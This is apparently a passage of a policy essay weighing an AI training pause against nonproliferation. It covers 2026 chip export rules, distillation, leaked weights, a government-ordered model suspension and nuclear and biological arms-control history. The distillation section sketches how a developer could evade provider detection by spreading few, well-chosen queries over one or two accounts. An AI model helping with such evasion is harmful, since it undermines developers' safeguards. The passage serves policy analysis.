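On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

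The department defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work together as one system. A company that rented 760 H100s would need more than 50 years to match Grok 4's training run, so the rule should cover any rental large enough for frontier training, if the exporter knows who the customer is. But a company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and run about 35 copies of Kimi K3 at each.

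It is too early to measure what the rule has achieved. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance half as fast and fall about six months further behind its previous pace every year. That would be a substantial delay for a rule that doesn't require China's consent, but it is only a forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause.

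Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already found a partial way around the shortage. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the new restrictions may delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.AI has instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, the shortage has set Z.AI back less than the delay suggests. A pause that limited chips but not research would also encourage developers to get more out of smaller models.

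### Distillation and leaked weights

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic could detect these campaigns because so many accounts behaved alike. Some researchers have needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples. A developer that needed so few could collect them through one or two accounts and look like an ordinary customer.

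In July 2026 Moonshot faced further allegations that it had distilled American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that the model approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had much less computing power. Distillation and good engineering would both help explain this, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

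American companies have since made distillation harder, and there are signs that this works. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on increasingly effective safeguards. This is one anonymous person's account, but it is plausible because a company that sells access to a model can change its defences whenever it notices a new way around them, without needing an inspector or a treaty.

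Once a model's weights leak, its developer can't change the safeguards on the leaked copies. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Neither model was dangerous, and in both cases the weights had left the developer's own servers before the leak, so these cases are a better guide to the risk of sharing weights with partners than to the security of a company that doesn't share them. They do suggest that the number of people with copies matters as much as how well the copies are secured.

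Laws have added little protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The category was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration declined to enforce from May 2025, when most companies would have had to comply. The Commerce Department formally abolished the category in November 2026, in the same document that tightened access to chips. So after almost two years there is no evidence on whether licensing weight exports would work.

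### How long restricted capabilities stayed scarce

Six months after Anthropic limited early access to Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to attack Firefox flaws that had already been repaired. Mythos can find new flaws, which is harder, so Anthropic's full advantage lasted at least about six months. That gave some defenders enough time to prepare.

OpenAI chose a narrower restriction in September. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but give the strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction depends on safeguards that separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. Someone who got around them could use the restricted abilities without stealing anything.

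One recent case concerns knowledge that AI models produced. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, tightening security around their most capable models, and adding safeguards to keep models from helping with new attacks.

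Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, describes two attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings do, although the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

This secrecy may not be needed indefinitely. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, so an attacker would gain much less from learning the secret once everyone has moved to them. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. This case is the clearest real example so far of the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends, and it suggests that nonproliferation can be temporary if defenders know exactly what to replace.

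But the companies may not have long before a third developer finds such weaknesses, since two of them did so independently within months, and the statement acknowledges that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Hospitals, banks and governments will probably take longer than two AI companies to replace their systems. The companies also have to guard the unreleased models, since anyone who stole one could presumably use it to find the weaknesses again. They justify their research as a way to give defenders time, and have not proposed stopping it.

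### Attempts to restrain the frontier

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. No leading lab paused, and no government intervened. Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, before the six months were over.

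The letter gave companies no way to check on one another and set no penalty for continuing. Its failure is good evidence that a request alone won't stop a race, but very weak evidence about how well governments could enforce a pause if they agreed on one.

The American government first forced a company to withdraw leading models in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software weaknesses, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification. The department withdrew the licence requirement in a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls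 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The order shows that a government can get a domestic company to switch off a commercial model very quickly, which would help enforce either a pause or nonproliferation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises strong objections to how officials acted. It criticizes the order as arbitrary because officials had no agreed test for when a model was too dangerous. It also points out that export law was not designed for this purpose and that the order came after customers had begun to rely on the models.

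Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-vetted organizations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for such models in early August but kept its text secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies have little real choice but to follow it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore download a Chinese model even while American officials delay the release of an American one.

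These orders governed who could use finished models and when. None was a frontier pause, because they didn't bar Anthropic or OpenAI from training better models. Anthropic kept the weights of both withdrawn models and could go on using its chips for research. In effect, the government enforced nonproliferation of frontier models for 18 days.

Compliance was also unusually easy to see, because millions of people can notice when a commercial model stops answering. Hardly anyone outside a company would notice if it secretly continued a training run. How quickly Anthropic obeyed in June is therefore weak evidence of how soon officials would catch a company that ignored a pause, and no evidence of how they would deal with a foreign company.

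### Comparing a long record with an empty one

Nonproliferation efforts have had public failures over the years, through smuggled chips, fraudulent accounts and leaked weights. Nobody has tried an agreed frontier pause, so its lack of such failures shouldn't count in its favour. Governments that tried one would probably face many of the same problems, starting with the chips already smuggled.

The smuggling figures don't apply directly to a pause, however. American officials have been trying to enforce their controls on China, which opposes them and lets dealers sell the banned chips openly. If China joined a pause, its police could close those dealers down. But dealers are partly visible because they need to attract customers, and a government secretly breaking a treaty would have no such need. A pause might therefore lead to less ordinary smuggling than export controls do, but the remaining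 violations would be larger and harder to find.

All of this evidence leaves out undetected violations. Epoch AI could still estimate hidden chip smuggling because it had partial data on both where chips disappeared and where dealers sold them. There is no similar check for stolen model weights, so a low number of known thefts could reflect either good security or thieves who avoid detection.

Governments could test these controls without waiting for a treaty by hiring teams to try to divert a known number of chips, distil a model or copy a set of harmless weights. They could then record how many attempts the inspectors and companies caught and how long it took. The results would be a much better basis for planning a pause or nonproliferation than a detection rate taken from tax evasion.

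## What earlier arms and research restraints show

Governments and scientists have halted dangerous work before, and governments have tried for more than half a century to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The planned length of these restraints was a poor guide to how long they lasted. A one-year halt to nuclear tests continued for almost three years and led to a permanent treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially had a term of only 25 years.

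### Three temporary halts

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people in many countries grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how this pressure led to a halt. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect tests, and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union did the same.

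All three countries rushed to complete extra tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after it. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the halt. If he had strictly enforced his condition, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

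In 1959 Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and extended the halt in nuclear testing by two months, Time reported. He then let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union had said it wouldn't test unless the Western powers did. The halt continued for the next 20 months, mainly because neither side wanted to be the first to break it. France had never joined, and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

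Nobody built the 170 posts, so each side relied on its own detectors and spies. In July 1961 a panel of American scientists reported that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret, since it could have tested underground without leaving evidence. They thought three to four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union a technological lead, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. Brown, the Pentagon's research director, replied in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering* that without evidence it seemed prudent to assume there had been secret tests. Rivals in an AI pause could easily reason the same way about secret research.

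The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would end the moratorium, then set off 45 explosions in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever tested. Soviet scientists had evidently been preparing while their government still observed the halt. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week, but his advisers argued for months about atmospheric testing, which the United States didn't resume until April 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. Critics of a temporary AI pause fear a similar rebound.

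Negotiators had meanwhile been trying to agree on a permanent ban, and had argued mostly about inspections. The Americans at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later considered five or six. The Soviets offered two or three, and finally none. The two sides disagreed for months over whether an American negotiator, speaking without an interpreter, had suggested two to four inspections or eight to ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A country behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

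The three governments avoided this problem in 1963 by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could detect without visiting one another. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no end date. It greatly reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing weapons underground. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) adds that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. An AI pause could end similarly, with a permanent limit on giant training runs and no effective limit on research.

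The recombinant DNA moratorium was much shorter. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Berg's group feared that bacteria with new genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. No law enforced the moratorium and nobody inspected laboratories, yet there is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking it.

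The halt ended seven months later at a conference in Asilomar, California, where about 140 scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its danger. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and it began to relax them within a few years as the danger came to look smaller. This is the best example of a temporary halt working as intended. But the scientists had proposed the halt themselves and had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next. Most of them lost only a few months of work, which is far less than AI companies would be giving up.

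In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments expected to make the viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. Officials also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. NIH told 21 projects to stop but later let ten of them continue. It could check compliance through its grants, but the pause didn't cover foreign or privately funded laboratories that took no federal money.

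Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH concluded that it did not cover coronavirus research the agency was funding, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics still dispute that decision. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal, similar to Carlsmith's approved steps. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until officials could write a new policy. If reviewers never settle which research is safe, a government may have to pause it more than once.

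### Nonproliferation with inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Several countries were unwilling to give up the option of a bomb forever, so the treaty was initially set to last 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

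Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Five of them had the bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed well below Kennedy's warning, since many countries also had powerful allies to protect them or found a bomb too expensive.

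Inspectors have been better at monitoring declared material than at finding secret programmes. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but it secretly worked on enriching uranium until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how far it had got. Inspections had to keep changing even after the treaty was extended indefinitely. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that choose to accept it.

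An indefinite term also helps a treaty survive disagreement among its members. Goodman (2026) explains in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the nonproliferation treaty's review conferences failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026, each time over a regional dispute. The treaty stayed in force because it didn't need renewing. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a fixed term and expired in February 2026 with no replacement. This is a reason to be careful about giving an AI pause a fixed term, because the members might fail to renew it even if most of them still wanted it.

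The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added limits, most of them temporary, to Iran's permanent treaty obligations. These limits made Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons credible. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. The main centrifuge limits were to last 10 years, the stockpile limit 15, and the monitoring of uranium mines and mills 25.

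The deal broke down long before those dates. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later, and by 2023 American officials thought it could make enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks. The inspections had worked, and the long breakout time had given other governments a chance to respond to cheating, but neither could keep a member from leaving. An AI agreement that set the permitted level by breakout time would have the same weakness.

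Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Inspectors have since lost track of enriched uranium they had previously measured. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors hadn't verified it for 17 months, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. They also didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

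Iran says it remains in the treaty, although some of its politicians want to leave. A former Iranian negotiator quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) says Iran fears that inspectors' information could reach the United States and Israel and help them choose targets. MIRI's draft treaty would allow military attacks as a last resort, which could create the same problem. A government that expected its rivals to bomb its data centres would have good reason not to tell inspectors where the data centres were.

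### A permanent ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no end date. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but no global agency inspects members or enforces the ban (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

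The Soviet Union was one of the countries responsible for administering the treaty, and violated it from the beginning. Around the time Western biologists paused their recombinant DNA work, the Soviet government set up a secret programme to use the same techniques for weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

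This history is discouraging for plans that depend on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects. If only 300 people understood the whole Soviet programme, and 15 years passed before one of them revealed it, the rate was one decisive disclosure per 4,500 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 287 informed members would have about a 6 percent chance of being exposed in a year. If each member instead had a 1 percent chance of exposing it that year, the project's chance of exposure would be 94 percent. The number 300 is a guess, and people can leave most countries today more easily than they could leave the Soviet Union. But a government willing to watch its scientists closely can evidently keep even a huge project secret for a long time.

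Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheaters and worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. Biological weapons programmes use much the same equipment as medical research, just as forbidden AI training uses the same chips as permitted work.

### Planned and actual lengths

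| Restraint | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | One year | Lasted 34 months; a permanent partial ban followed in 1963 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Until a conference | Lasted seven months; safety rules followed |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Until a policy review finished | Lasted 38 months; case-by-case review followed, then another pause in 2025 |
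| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years | Became indefinite in 1995 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Unlimited | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the start |
| Iran deal, 2015 | 10 to 25 years for its main limits | The United States left after three years |

These cases only partly support the claim that a pause can be time-limited while nonproliferation is open-ended. All three halts ended, but permanent controls replaced two of them, and the government revived the third. The need for rules about the work lasted longer than the complete stop on it.

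Nonproliferation has more often been open-ended, though not always from the start. Governments wanted the nuclear nonproliferation treaty to continue in 1995 because bombs were as dangerous as they had been in 1970. They will probably also want controls to continue on AI that can help build biological weapons, unless defences improve. The claim is therefore right about why people want nonproliferation to last, but it overstates how easily a pause ends.

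Six famous cases aren't enough to establish how often each kind of restraint succeeds, and they differ in more than how long they lasted. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended well because experience eventually showed that most of the work was safe, while the test moratorium ended badly because the rivals never resolved the dispute behind it. An AI pause could end well if researchers made quick progress on alignment, or badly if they were still arguing when it was due to end.

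### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Many critics doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) compares nuclear nonproliferation to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but the essay argues that AI chips don't, because a few companies' dominance is temporary and China has strong reasons to catch up. It also points out that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Governments trying to contain AI would therefore find it harder to agree on what to forbid.

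Nuclear inspectors can also draw a clearer line between peaceful and military work than AI inspectors can. A power plant doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, so the United States has been able to make nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries to prevent proliferation. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, since a system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This makes selective rules hard to enforce under either a pause or nonproliferation.

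The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that governments might need new powers for each new AI capability, whereas they didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. The essay also gives the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s as a better precedent for model weights than uranium. Officials restricted exports, proposed built-in access for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. People had strong commercial reasons to spread the software and could copy it easily, as is also true of AI models. However, governments could tolerate the spread of encryption because it was mostly beneficial, and they might try much harder to contain a model that could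 help kill millions of people.

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards are not enough once people can run capable models on their own hardware. They suggest taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, to encourage them to add protections or limit access. The tax could discourage a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

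Supporters of a pause reply that the AI supply chain is in some ways easier to control than the nuclear one. Centrifuges spin at 50,000 to 100,000 revolutions a minute and need special steel or carbon fibre, but each part usually has at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. The most advanced chip-printing machines come only from ASML, which builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each and depends on Carl Zeiss alone for their optics. Inspectors can track 60 enormous machines much more easily than thousands of small centrifuge parts.

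Critics and supporters of the nuclear comparison are mostly discussing different problems. The concentrated supply chain helps governments prevent new training but not the copying of existing models, so the comparison fits a pause better than it fits AI nonproliferation. AI Frontiers may still be right that the concentration won't last, in which case a pause would get harder to enforce as new suppliers appeared.

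The nuclear comparison also fails because AI training methods may be improving much faster than centrifuges did, which matters for both restraints. Making enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each of Iran's older centrifuges did about one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed about a year, and about as long the following year. If centrifuges had improved tenfold annually, as AI training methods may be doing, the same number of up-to-date machines would have needed only five weeks by then. The Iran deal restricted research on better centrifuges because they would have shortened the time needed, but that research required specialised equipment that inspectors could look for. AI researchers can make progress with only a few chips. They can also use AI to help with their research, whereas having one bomb doesn't help a country enrich uranium for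 the next.

Distrust may be a greater obstacle than technology. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI's red lines and crisis hotlines but not for enforcement, because a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. The test moratorium suggests this claim is too strong. Three rival powers kept it going for almost three years, although American officials couldn't rule out secret Soviet tests and some thought it wise to assume they were happening. But American scientists thought a cheater would need three or four years to pull ahead. If a violator of an AI pause needed only one year, governments would have much less reason to be patient.
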